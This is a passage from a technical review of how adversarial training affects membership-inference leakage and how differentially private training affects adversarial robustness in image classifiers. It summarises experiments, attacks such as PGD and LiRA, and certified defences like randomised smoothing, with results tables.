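- TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the original image with a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the original and altered versions.

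The other three are verified defences, which compute an upper limit on the loss anywhere within the radius and train the model to lower that limit. If the limit is low enough for an image, no permitted change can fool the model on that image. The three methods differ in how they calculate the limit.

The experiments used Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a Yale dataset of 2,414 photographs of 38 people's faces. The table shows the accuracy of the best threshold attack on each model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

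| Training method | Yale faces | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| TRADES | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Verified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Verified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

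Like Chang and Shokri, Song and colleagues used the best possible thresholds. The Yale test set has only 514 images, so this probably inflates the Yale figures by a point or two for both defended and undefended models. Most of the increases on Yale are much larger.

All six defences made models more vulnerable to membership inference on the Yale faces, but on Fashion MNIST the three verified defences made the attack less accurate, so the paper's conclusion that all six increase vulnerability doesn't hold for every dataset. The verified models on Fashion MNIST fitted even their training data poorly, with clean training accuracy between 75% and 90%, which left little difference between training and test images to exploit. A verified defence uses a limit that overstates the true worst case, which in effect makes the neighbourhood around each image larger and harder to fit. The Fashion MNIST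 results also don't support the claim in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, that the leakage is a broad trade-off that holds for verified defences too.

A follow-up experiment supports the explanation that these models leaked little because they fitted poorly. Song and colleagues applied the duality method to only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set and few enough for the network to fit. Attack accuracy was 71.5% without a defence and rose to 78.5% at a radius of 0.75/255. At larger radii the network began to fail on its training images, and attack accuracy fell to 72.7% by 1.5/255.

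### Radius and model size

For PGD adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a larger perturbation radius led to more leakage. Each robust accuracy below is measured against perturbations within that model's own radius.

| Radius | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.0% | – | – | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
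| 4/255 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Half of the total increase in attack accuracy occurred by a radius of 2/255, where clean accuracy was barely lower than without a defence. Choosing a small radius to preserve clean accuracy therefore still leaves much of the added privacy risk. Using adversarial examples for only part of the training data lowered attack accuracy somewhat. At a radius of 8/255, it was 67.2% when half the images were adversarial and 72.2% when three-quarters were.

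Larger networks also leaked more. A small network can't fit all the neighbourhoods, so its robust accuracy is low even on the training images. As Song and colleagues widened the layers, robust training accuracy and attack accuracy both rose. Fitting the data at a radius of 8/255 required a network four times as wide as at 2/255. Since high robustness requires a large network, developers can't easily avoid leakage by choosing a small one.

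### Does the result survive a stronger attack?

The threshold attacks above give little evidence of whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence, because the simple rule that catches 96.1% of members also mislabels 46.6% of non-members as members. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that the overall accuracy of such attacks can be misleading. On ordinary CIFAR-100 models (100 classes of small photographs), an attack that thresholds the model's highest confidence was 75.6% accurate overall, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught only 0.08% of members, no better than guessing. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, was 80.3% accurate overall and caught 25.7% of members at the same false-positive rate.

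The threshold attack fails because the images a model memorises most tend to be atypical. Even after training on an atypical image, the model may be less confident about it than about a typical image it has never seen. A single threshold strict enough to exclude typical unseen images therefore also excludes the memorised atypical ones. LiRA avoids this by using shadow models to set a separate standard for each image.

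Li and colleagues then used LiRA to test adversarial training again. For each method, they trained 128 models on about 30,000 images each and attacked ten of them. They tested PGD and TRADES, with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the model's parameters as well as the images during training. AWP favours parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Each cell below gives robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, followed by the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate. SVHN is a set of colour photographs of digits.

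| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0%, 8.2% | 0%, 34.2% | 0%, 5.3% |
| PGD | 38.8%, 23.8% | 16.9%, 68.6% | 45.2%, 10.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2%, 17.9% | 19.7%, 60.2% | 47.4%, 10.3% |
| PGD with AWP | 45.9%, 10.6% | 23.9%, 39.9% | 43.7%, 8.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8%, 12.4% | 23.3%, 57.5% | 46.2%, 8.5% |

The main finding of Song and colleagues therefore holds. LiRA identified more training-set members for every robust model than for the undefended one, and PGD training at least doubled the rate on all three datasets. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) obtained similar rates on larger networks with PGD training (20% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100), but they did not attack an undefended model for comparison.

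But greater robustness did not always mean greater leakage. On both CIFAR datasets, adding AWP to PGD training made the model more robust and removed about five-sixths of the excess leakage. The remaining excess on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points, less than the variation between models. AWP also slightly raised accuracy on clean test images over plain PGD training, so the improvement in privacy didn't come from making the classifier less accurate. AWP helped less on SVHN, where it removed only about a third of PGD's excess leakage and slightly lowered its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it made little difference to the leakage from TRADES.

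LiRA's success also tended to rise with the radius, at least up to 8/255, so the two papers agree on this point. Increasing the radius of a single method generally makes a model both more robust and more prone to leak training data, but robustness is a poor guide to which of several methods will leak more.

Li and colleagues also examined which images become more exposed. They measured memorisation much as Chang and Shokri had, but used a model's chance of classifying the image correctly instead of its loss. Among 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, PGD training generally raised the memorisation score, because the model memorised many images that an ordinary model did not. Images already heavily memorised had little room to become more exposed, so the extra risk falls largely on images that would otherwise have been fairly safe.

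The absolute rates may be inaccurate. Each training set was half of one fixed pool, a design that Jälkö and colleagues found can make members look easier to identify than they are. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that LiRA is weaker against models trained with good measures against overfitting. These problems affect comparisons between robust and ordinary models less, because Li and colleagues attacked both in the same way.

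The choice of attack can still change the comparison. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that adjusts each image's score for how hard the image is for models that haven't trained on it. On CIFAR-10, it identified 7.2% of members without a defence and 15.4% with PGD, but only 7.3% to 7.5% with the other three methods. A study that used only this attack might have concluded that those three methods did not reduce privacy, but LiRA attacks showed that they did, most clearly for TRADES.

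Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of their images, a routine precaution against overfitting. When Li and colleagues left this step out of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 20.4% of members instead of 8.2%. Keeping the step but switching to PGD training raised the rate from 8.2% to 23.8%, so adversarial training can expose about as much as omitting the cropping and flipping.

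### Can better generalisation remove the excess?

If the leakage comes from robustness that fails to carry over to new images, improving robustness on new images should reduce the leakage. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to PGD training to make the network's scores for original and altered images follow similar distributions. On the Yale faces, robust test accuracy rose from 77.6% to 88.5% and attack accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, still above the 55.9% for the undefended model. On Fashion MNIST, robust test accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.7% and attack accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%.

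The Fashion MNIST model was thus far more robust than the undefended one and also less vulnerable to membership inference. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 87.0% against 92.2%, and it was tested only with threshold attacks, so LiRA might have found more leakage. Even so, this result and the AWP results are good evidence that the conflict between robustness and privacy depends on the training method. Song and colleagues leave open whether that conflict is fundamental.

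Hiding the model's confidence is less promising. Song and colleagues divided the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes every prediction look less certain without changing any labels. This made their threshold attacks less accurate, but an attacker could ignore confidence and check only whether the model still predicts the correct label after a PGD alteration. On the Fashion MNIST model with plain PGD training, that check is right 64.4% of the time, almost the same as the best threshold attack before the scores were divided.

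More training data reduces leakage, but it may help ordinary models more than robust ones. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, worked this out for a simple linear classifier. Each feature of an example follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. Hayes measures overfitting by how much the average loss on new examples exceeds the average loss on the n training examples. This loss gap is proportional to

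e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

for ordinary training, and to

e^(−n(μ−r)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(μ+r)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

for adversarial training with radius r. The factor in front is the same in both cases.

With μ = σ = 1, r = 0.5 and ten training examples, the gap is about 40 times as large under adversarial training. In this model, training mainly determines the sign of each parameter. Ordinary training makes a parameter positive if the average of the corresponding feature in the training data (with signs reversed for the negative class) is above 0. When that average is positive, adversarial training makes the parameter positive only if the average is above 0.5. The true average is 1, so chance variation in a small sample is much more likely to bring the sample average below 0.5 than below 0. The parameters therefore depend more on which examples are in the training data under adversarial training.

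As n grows, both gaps shrink towards zero, so enough data would remove this source of leakage. Under these formulas, adversarial training can also improve privacy. At r = 2μ, its gap is smaller than ordinary training's for every n. But a change of that size can move an example from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, so a good classifier should change its answer. Hayes acknowledges that such inputs are not really adversarial examples.

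Hayes found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10 at the more reasonable radius of 8/255. With only 200 to 500 training images, robust models were at least as resistant to membership inference as ordinary ones. With more data, leakage fell in both, but faster in the ordinary models, so the robust ones became more exposed. A few hundred images are too few to train a good CIFAR-10 classifier, so this exception has little practical value.

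Another possible remedy is early stopping, or ending training before the model fits its training data too closely. Hayes cites earlier work in which early stopping reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that longer training makes models more vulnerable to membership inference, and recommends early stopping as the baseline that any new privacy defence should beat. These findings suggest that early stopping would also reduce leakage from robust models, but they don't show that leakage would fall to the level of a model trained without adversarial training.

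### Classes, patients and other kinds of data

Leakage from a robust model can differ greatly between classes. Song and colleagues trained a separate attack for each CIFAR-10 class. Each attack used the model's responses to nine altered versions of an image, one aimed at each wrong label. They tuned the attack on 1,000 images per class and tested it on the rest, which avoids the inflation described above. Attack accuracy was 90.6% for cats, 84.5% for deer and 68.9% for cars. They did not repeat the test on an undefended model, so adversarial training may not have caused the differences.

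These differences are between classes, and none of the experiments above compared demographic groups. The nearest evidence concerns medical models in general. Menten and co-authors audited diagnostic models patient by patient, since one patient often contributes several similar records. Nature Asia reports that the results indicate underrepresented groups may face disproportionately high risks. If adversarial training mostly exposes examples that were previously safe, as the CIFAR-100 results suggest, it could even narrow the gap between groups while raising everyone's risk. Testing this would require attack results for each group, with and without adversarial training.

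With medical data, an attacker may also be able to recognise a patient from records the model has never seen. Baninajjar, Aminifar and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *Robustness and Privacy Interplay in Patient Membership Inference*. In personalised models, robust training can produce internal representations with patterns specific to one person. An attacker can use these patterns to infer that a patient's data was in the training set without having any of the training samples.

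This would be a more practical threat than the attacks on CIFAR-10, where the attacker needs the exact image to test whether the model was trained on it. Few outsiders have a patient's original recording, but some might obtain a new one. However, the result applies to personalised models, and a model trained on thousands of patients may retain much less about each.

There is little evidence outside images and medicine. Song and colleagues trained a small network to recognise activities such as walking or sitting from smartphone sensors, and PGD training raised attack accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1%. Li and colleagues studied other training methods on shopping and location records, but left out adversarial training because such data has no standard definition of an adversarial example.

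These results may not hold for large language models. Changing a prompt replaces whole words or characters, so there is no direct equivalent of shifting every pixel slightly. Language models also train on far more data and often see each passage only a few times, which gives them less opportunity to memorise it. To find out whether adversarial training makes them reveal more of their training text, researchers would have to attack models that differ only in whether they were trained adversarially.

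## Are differentially private models easier to fool?

Private training often makes image classifiers easier to fool with adversarial examples. Differential privacy does not limit how a finished model responds to an altered input, so its effect on robustness depends on how clipping and noise change the model during training. Two models with the same privacy budget can differ more in robustness than a private model differs from a non-private one. Adding adversarial training to private training usually improves robustness, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and can fail badly in large networks.

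### Lower accuracy under attack

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, one with ordinary SGD and one with DP-SGD (C = 1, σ = 1.3, ε below 5), then attacked both with 40 steps of PGD. The attack radius is measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range.

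| Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At a radius of 0.1, the private model is 20 points less accurate, and less than 3 of those points come from its lower clean accuracy. The gap shrinks at larger radii only because both models misclassify nearly every image.

Other measurements also suggested that the private model was easier to fool. Its nearest decision boundary was about 15% closer to an image, as estimated with a straight-line approximation, and its loss curved much more sharply as the input changed. On CIFAR-10, the boundaries were about 11% closer. Tursynbek and colleagues did not compare accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 because the private model was already 11 percentage points less accurate on clean images, so their evidence there is indirect.

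The private MNIST model was also less accurate on images with corruption that wasn't adversarial. On test images with 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary model. Changing the brightness cut the private model's accuracy to 27.6% but barely affected the ordinary model's.

Tursynbek and colleagues found that more noise made the private model less robust, and so did a lower clipping bound when the noise stayed the same. But at very high clipping bounds, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step version of PGD, unexpectedly stopped falling as the radius grew, and it settled at a higher level when the bound was higher. The researchers suggested that the larger noise at these bounds had helped the network find more robust parameters.

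### When an attack fails but the model isn't safe

Another explanation is gradient masking. PGD and FGSM use the gradient of the loss to decide how to alter each pixel. If that gradient is zero or unreliable, the attack fails even though a small change that would fool the model still exists. For example, a network might give the right label a score hundreds of points above all the others. The computer then rounds the other labels' probabilities to zero, which makes the gradient zero too, so PGD never moves from its starting image.

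In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) tested this possibility on MNIST with two small networks, the standard LeNet design and a custom one. Besides PGD, they used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small steps, checking each time that the model still gets it wrong.

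The boundary attack showed that setting C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3 made the custom network easier to fool, although PGD alone made these settings seem safer. PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which the boundary attack fooled each model with a total change of at most 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

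| Training | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| C = 10, no noise | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| C = 5, σ = 1.3 | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| C = 10, σ = 2 | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| C = 10, σ = 3 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Transferred attacks gave similar evidence. In a transferred attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, so the attack doesn't use the second model's gradients. The custom networks where PGD had stalled were among the easiest to fool this way. Examples also transferred better from ordinary models to private ones than from private models to ordinary ones, and better still between private models.

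PGD stalled because of the networks' gradients. Boenisch and colleagues found that more of the gradients were exactly zero in the private networks than in the ordinary ones. In the custom network, the remaining gradients ranged from about −200 to 200 with privacy, compared with −10 to 10 without it.

Boenisch and colleagues then deliberately chose settings that would cause gradient masking. One of the resulting models (C = 5, σ = 2) looked slightly more robust than the ordinary one under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. The attack needed a total change of 1.34, against 1.20 for the ordinary model. But the boundary attack fooled the masked model on 95.3% of images and the ordinary one on 19.1%. These percentages measure how often altered images fooled the models, although Cresswell describes them as success rates for membership inference.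 The 95.3% is not typical of private training, because it comes from a model designed to have masked gradients.

In the same experiments, some private models were about as robust as ordinary ones. With C = 1 and σ = 1.3, the private custom network was only slightly easier to fool than the ordinary version. When the boundary attack could make a total change of up to 2, it succeeded less often on the private models than on the ordinary ones (76% against 79% for LeNet, and 71% against 83% for the custom network).

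All the models with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, whatever their clipping bound C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so raising C from 1 to 10 makes it ten times as large, but each person's maximum contribution also grows tenfold, which leaves ε unchanged. In the custom network, the higher bound raised the attack's success rate from 22% to 87% without improving privacy.

### A private model that was harder to fool

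*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) provides the best evidence on the other side. Bu and Zhang trained only a linear classifier to label CIFAR-10 images, using features from a frozen network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They then searched for the clipping bound and learning rate that gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD at a radius of 2/255. The table compares these models with models tuned for clean accuracy and with adversarially trained ones. The private models have ε = 2.

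| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| Private, adversarial training | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 53.6% |

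Bu and Zhang emphasise that the private model had 69% robust accuracy at 4/255, 15 points above the ordinary model (16 in their abstract). Under a different attack, with the total change limited to 0.5, the private model reached 72% and the ordinary one 63%.

The private model leads by only 1 point at 2/255, the radius at which Bu and Zhang tuned both models. Its larger leads appear at radii for which they had tuned neither model, and tuning the ordinary model at 4/255 might have closed some of the gap. The ordinary model was almost 5 points more accurate on unaltered images, so it had room to trade some of that accuracy for robustness.

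Neither model in the main comparison had adversarial training. When the ordinary classifier was given it, that classifier kept 83% accuracy at 4/255, compared with the private model's 69%, and was also more accurate on clean images. So these results are evidence that privacy need not reduce robustness, but they give no reason to use private training as a defence against adversarial examples.

The attacks were reasonable but limited. Bu and Zhang used 20 steps of PGD and also APGD, a variant that sets step sizes automatically, and got nearly identical results. Accuracy fell almost to zero at 16/255, so the results show no sign of the plateau that Boenisch and colleagues found. But every attack relied on gradients. A boundary attack or a transferred attack would have been a useful check, especially because the adversarially trained linear classifier kept 67% accuracy at 8/255, while a whole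 network that other researchers had trained adversarially kept only 53% in the same comparison. The pre-trained features may be unusually good, or the attacks may have been too weak.

The results are more mixed for networks trained in full. On Fashion MNIST at 8/255, a private network at ε = 2 kept 55% accuracy and an ordinary one 47%. On MNIST at 16/255, the private network kept 78% and the ordinary one 82%. The largest test used a network that judged whether celebrities were smiling. At 2/255, the private and ordinary versions both had about 1% accuracy, so calling them similarly robust means very little. When the attack limited the total change instead, the ordinary network kept 67% and the private ones between 47% and 57%.

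### What reconciles the two sides

Most of the disagreement comes from the training settings. In one set of experiments at ε = 2, Bu and Zhang raised the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2. Clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.7%, while robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 81% to 27%. Both models had the same privacy guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the learning rate.

This makes tuning harder than it was for group fairness, where tuning for overall accuracy brought most of the available benefit. Here, a developer who tuned for overall accuracy might choose one of the easiest models to fool. In the table above, when both models are tuned for accuracy, the private one is much less robust than the ordinary one, which agrees with the earlier papers.

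Bu and Zhang recommend small clipping bounds, and Boenisch and colleagues' results also fit this advice, because their private models were close to ordinary ones at C = 1 and did worst at C = 10. The two sides therefore agree about the effect of poor settings, and Bu and Zhang add that good settings sometimes exist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites both sides in its review of earlier work, saying that private training can make models vulnerable but that private models can also be robust.

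Pre-training probably helps too, because a linear classifier on fixed features has far fewer parameters for the noise to disturb than a whole network. Noise is harmful in theory as well as in experiments. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* derives an upper bound on adversarial loss for DP-SGD that rises with the amount of noise.

Clipping, however, can sometimes make a model more robust. Bu and Zhang show this with two classes of points, one tightly clustered and the other widely scattered. The most accurate boundary lies close to the tight cluster, because points from the scattered class often stray in that direction. But a small perturbation can then move much of the tight cluster across the boundary, so the most robust boundary lies further away. In ordinary training, the stray points have the longest gradients and move the boundary towards the cluster. Clipping shortens these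 gradients, so the boundary ends up nearer to the most robust position.

Bu and Zhang proved that if the private boundary lies on this side of the most accurate one, there is some radius at which no linear classifier is more robust than the private one. The proof covers a classifier that learns only the position of its boundary, and it doesn't show that the radius will matter in practice. Their argument that clipping moves the boundary in the right direction also leaves out the noise. The added robustness comes with lower clean accuracy for the scattered class, just as groups with long gradients lost accuracy in the fairness experiments.

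An average can also hide opposite effects on different images. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) measured how steeply the loss rose around each MNIST test image. For most images, the loss rose less steeply in the private model than in the ordinary one, but for a second group it rose very steeply, probably because clipping had kept the private model from learning rare and difficult examples. A private model might therefore be harder to fool on typical images and easier to fool on unusual ones, and its overall robust accuracy would depend on the mix of images in the test set.

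### Counting one person's images once

A developer who wants both privacy and robustness can run adversarial training with DP-SGD. They must combine the gradients from one person's clean and altered images before clipping, because gradients clipped separately could add up to more than the bound C.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1, and someone's clean and altered photographs have gradients (0.9, 1.2) and (0.9, −1.2), each of length 1.5. If the developer clips them as separate examples, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which add up to (1.2, 0). This person's contribution then has length 1.2, which exceeds C, so the noise is no longer sufficient to hide it.

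Wu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradients of all the versions first and clipping the result:

contribution of person i = clip[(1/(K + 1)) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢʲ, yᵢ)], summed over j = 0, …, K.

Here xᵢ⁰ is the clean image and the other K versions are altered. In the example, the average is (0.9, 0), which is already within the bound. Removing the person from the dataset removes all K + 1 versions together, and the batch's sum changes by at most C. (Clipping each gradient and then averaging would also satisfy the bound, but in this example it would shorten the contribution to 0.6 for no benefit.)

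*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also raises the worry that the method that creates the altered images is not itself private. With PGD, this should not weaken the guarantee. PGD alters a person's image using only that image, its label and the current model, and DP-SGD already protects the information in the current model. For a given model, removing one person therefore leaves everyone else's altered images unchanged. Wu and colleagues accordingly count no extra privacy loss for altered images, whether from an attack or from random noise. The argument would fail if the developer used several people's images to alter each image.

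### What the combination costs

In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) trained four models on MNIST: one with differential privacy, one with adversarial training, one with both and one with neither. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the two methods. The private models used ε = 3.8, and the adversarially trained models used a perturbation radius of 0.3.

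| | No adversarial training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Privacy | 96.1% | 94.4% |

These are clean accuracies. Privacy alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and adversarial training alone raised it by 0.2, so if the effects added up, the combined model would have 96.3% accuracy. It has 94.4%, about 2 points lower. The difference is small, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies between runs.

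Adversarial training made the private models more robust, but the gain was slightly smaller than for the ordinary models. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and a radius of 8/255. Hayes and colleagues expected this because the total noise grows with the size of the model and its inputs.

They also derived limits on how slowly training lowers the loss in logistic regression, where they could work out the effect of each method. Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes with a margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The limit for ordinary training contains a term proportional to

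(log t / γ)²,

where t is the number of steps. Adversarial training with radius r replaces γ with γ − r, because an attacker can move every example that much closer to the boundary. With a margin of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the squared term is four times as large. Privacy adds terms proportional to the noise variance multiplied by the number of input features. The two penalties enter the limit almost independently, so this analysis doesn't predict the extra loss on MNIST. But Hayes and colleagues don't claim that their limits are tight, and actual training could behave differently.

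The curvature of the loss offers a better explanation. In their logistic model, the adversarial loss at its lowest point has a curvature of

r / (2‖θ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of parameters. A larger radius makes the loss curve more sharply. Clipping does so as well, by keeping the parameters small. (This is curvature as the parameters change, whereas Tursynbek and colleagues measured it as the input changes.) Hayes and colleagues trained 2,500 classifiers on MNIST with different radii and clipping bounds, and another 2,500 with different radii and privacy budgets. Those with sharper curvature were generally less accurate on new images. Tran and colleagues' formula for the harm from noise suggests another problem. It is proportional to curvature, so the same privacy noise should do more damage to a model that adversarial training has made more sharply curved.

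### Large networks and a substitute for privacy noise

Luo and Li report a much larger loss after adding DP-SGD to PGD training of ResNet-50, a large image network. They used a clipping bound of 10 and a noise multiplier σ of only 0.05.

| Dataset | Measure | PGD training | PGD training with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 81.3% | 38.6% |
| | Robust accuracy | 36.0% | 23.9% |
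| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 50.9% | 31.3% |
| | Robust accuracy | 15.8% | 13.2% |

(The abstract gives the last clean accuracy as 20.35%, without explaining the difference.)

Luo and Li describe their noise as small. It is small by the standards of a privacy guarantee, but not compared with the gradients. The noise multiplier, 0.05, is 26 times smaller than the one in Tursynbek and colleagues' experiment, and ε, which Luo and Li don't state, would probably be far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in every coordinate, where 10 is the maximum gradient length. ResNet-50 has more than 23 million parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 2,400. To match it, a batch would need about 240 examples whose gradients all had the maximum length and pointed the same way.

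Adversarial training also accounts for only part of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same DP-SGD settings without adversarial training cut clean accuracy by 16 points, from 70.1% to 54.1%, compared with 20 points when the two were combined. Luo and Li conclude that directly combining the methods is not viable, but Bu and Zhang's linear classifier had 90.5% clean accuracy with both private and adversarial training at ε = 2. The combination seems workable when a good pre-trained network leaves little to learn, but it seems to greatly reduce accuracy when a large network has to learn everything from noisy gradients.

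As a substitute, Luo and Li propose DeMem, which has no privacy noise. It adds a penalty to the usual loss, based on how much the losses in a batch differ from one another:

average loss + λ · (variance of the losses),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it reduced the share of members that LiRA caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 20.3% to 12.4%, while robust accuracy fell by only 1 point. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the rate fell from 67.2% to 64.7%. With TRADES, DeMem also reduced leakage on both datasets, but robust accuracy fell by about 2 points.

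The reason for the improvement is unclear. Luo and Li found that the examples a model memorises most tend to have high losses, and they intend the penalty to stop the model from memorising them. But a model can reduce the variance by fitting high-loss examples more closely. In the gradient, each example's weight is proportional to

1 + 2λ · (its loss − the average loss),

so examples with above-average losses get more weight than before. The leakage may have fallen because the penalty stops the other examples' losses from becoming extremely low, which would make those examples harder to recognise as members.

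DeMem has no differential privacy guarantee, so the only evidence that it protects privacy is that attacks on it have failed. Luo and Li used LiRA, a strong attack, but reported averages over the whole dataset, so a few training images could remain almost as exposed as before.

Private training also tends to make a model behave similarly on training data and new data. Kulynych and colleagues used this idea to reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness carries over poorly to new images and the model leaks information about its training data. Some private training techniques can therefore be useful in adversarial training even when a full privacy guarantee is impractical.

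### Certified robustness with a privacy guarantee

Unlike a test with PGD, a certificate proves that no change within a given radius can alter the model's answer on a particular input. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer is safe against any total change smaller than

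(s/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the standard bell curve. With s = 0.25, an answer that wins by 90% to 10% is safe up to a change of 0.32. One that wins by 60% to 40% is safe only up to 0.06. Since the developer estimates the probabilities from samples, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Randomized smoothing gives useful robustness certificates only if the model is accurate on noisy images. Wu and colleagues' method, DP-CERT, trains on noisy or adversarially altered copies of each image and averages the copies' gradients before clipping. Smoothing happens after training and doesn't access the training data, so it uses no privacy budget.

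The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and can certify for a total change of 0.25. The private models have ε = 3, and DP-CERT here uses random noise. All the CIFAR-10 models started from a pre-trained network.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
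| DP-CERT | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

DP-SGD alone did better than ordinary training on MNIST and worse on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is further evidence that privacy doesn't always reduce robustness. DP-CERT did much better on all three. Its clean accuracy matched DP-SGD's on MNIST and was 1 point lower on Fashion MNIST and 2 points lower on CIFAR-10. Adversarially altered copies raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.3% but made almost no difference on the other datasets, so Wu and colleagues recommend random noise, which takes much less computation.

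The comparison doesn't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, because the ordinary models were trained without noisy images, and a non-private model trained with them might have done better than DP-CERT. The 42% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also for a fairly small change to the image. With the same method and stronger smoothing (s = 1), certified accuracy for a change of the same size fell to 25%.

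### Noise on pixels protects predictions, not training data

Some certified defences use the mathematics of differential privacy without making training private. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, describe one called PixelDP. It treats a single image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. When the model makes a prediction, random noise on the image or inside the network ensures that a small change to the pixels can change the average score for any label only slightly:

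average score on x ≤ e^ε · average score on x′ + δ.

This has the same form as the definition of differential privacy in training, but x and x′ are now two versions of one image, and the randomness is in the prediction. Ignoring δ, if the highest score is more than e^(2ε) times the next highest, no permitted change to the image can reverse their order. With ε = 0.5, this factor is about 2.7, so a prediction with top scores of 0.7 and 0.2 would be certified, but one with 0.6 and 0.3 would not.

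A PixelDP certificate does not limit what the model reveals about its training data. A model could memorise every training photograph and still give stable answers on noisy images. DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example but does not certify any predictions. It is therefore ambiguous to say that a model "satisfies differential privacy" without specifying whether what may change is a person's record in the training data or a few pixels in an input.

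A developer can guarantee both privacy and robustness by combining the two kinds of protection. Phan and colleagues add noise to the training images and to the network's inner layers. They create adversarial examples only from the noisy images, so those examples contain only information that the noise already protects. They then derive a robustness certificate from the noise at prediction time. Wu and colleagues use DP-SGD to protect the training data and, separately, smoothing to protect the predictions. Their method is simpler, and on CIFAR-10 it certified more images than Phan and colleagues reported for theirs at the same privacy budget, although the networks were different.

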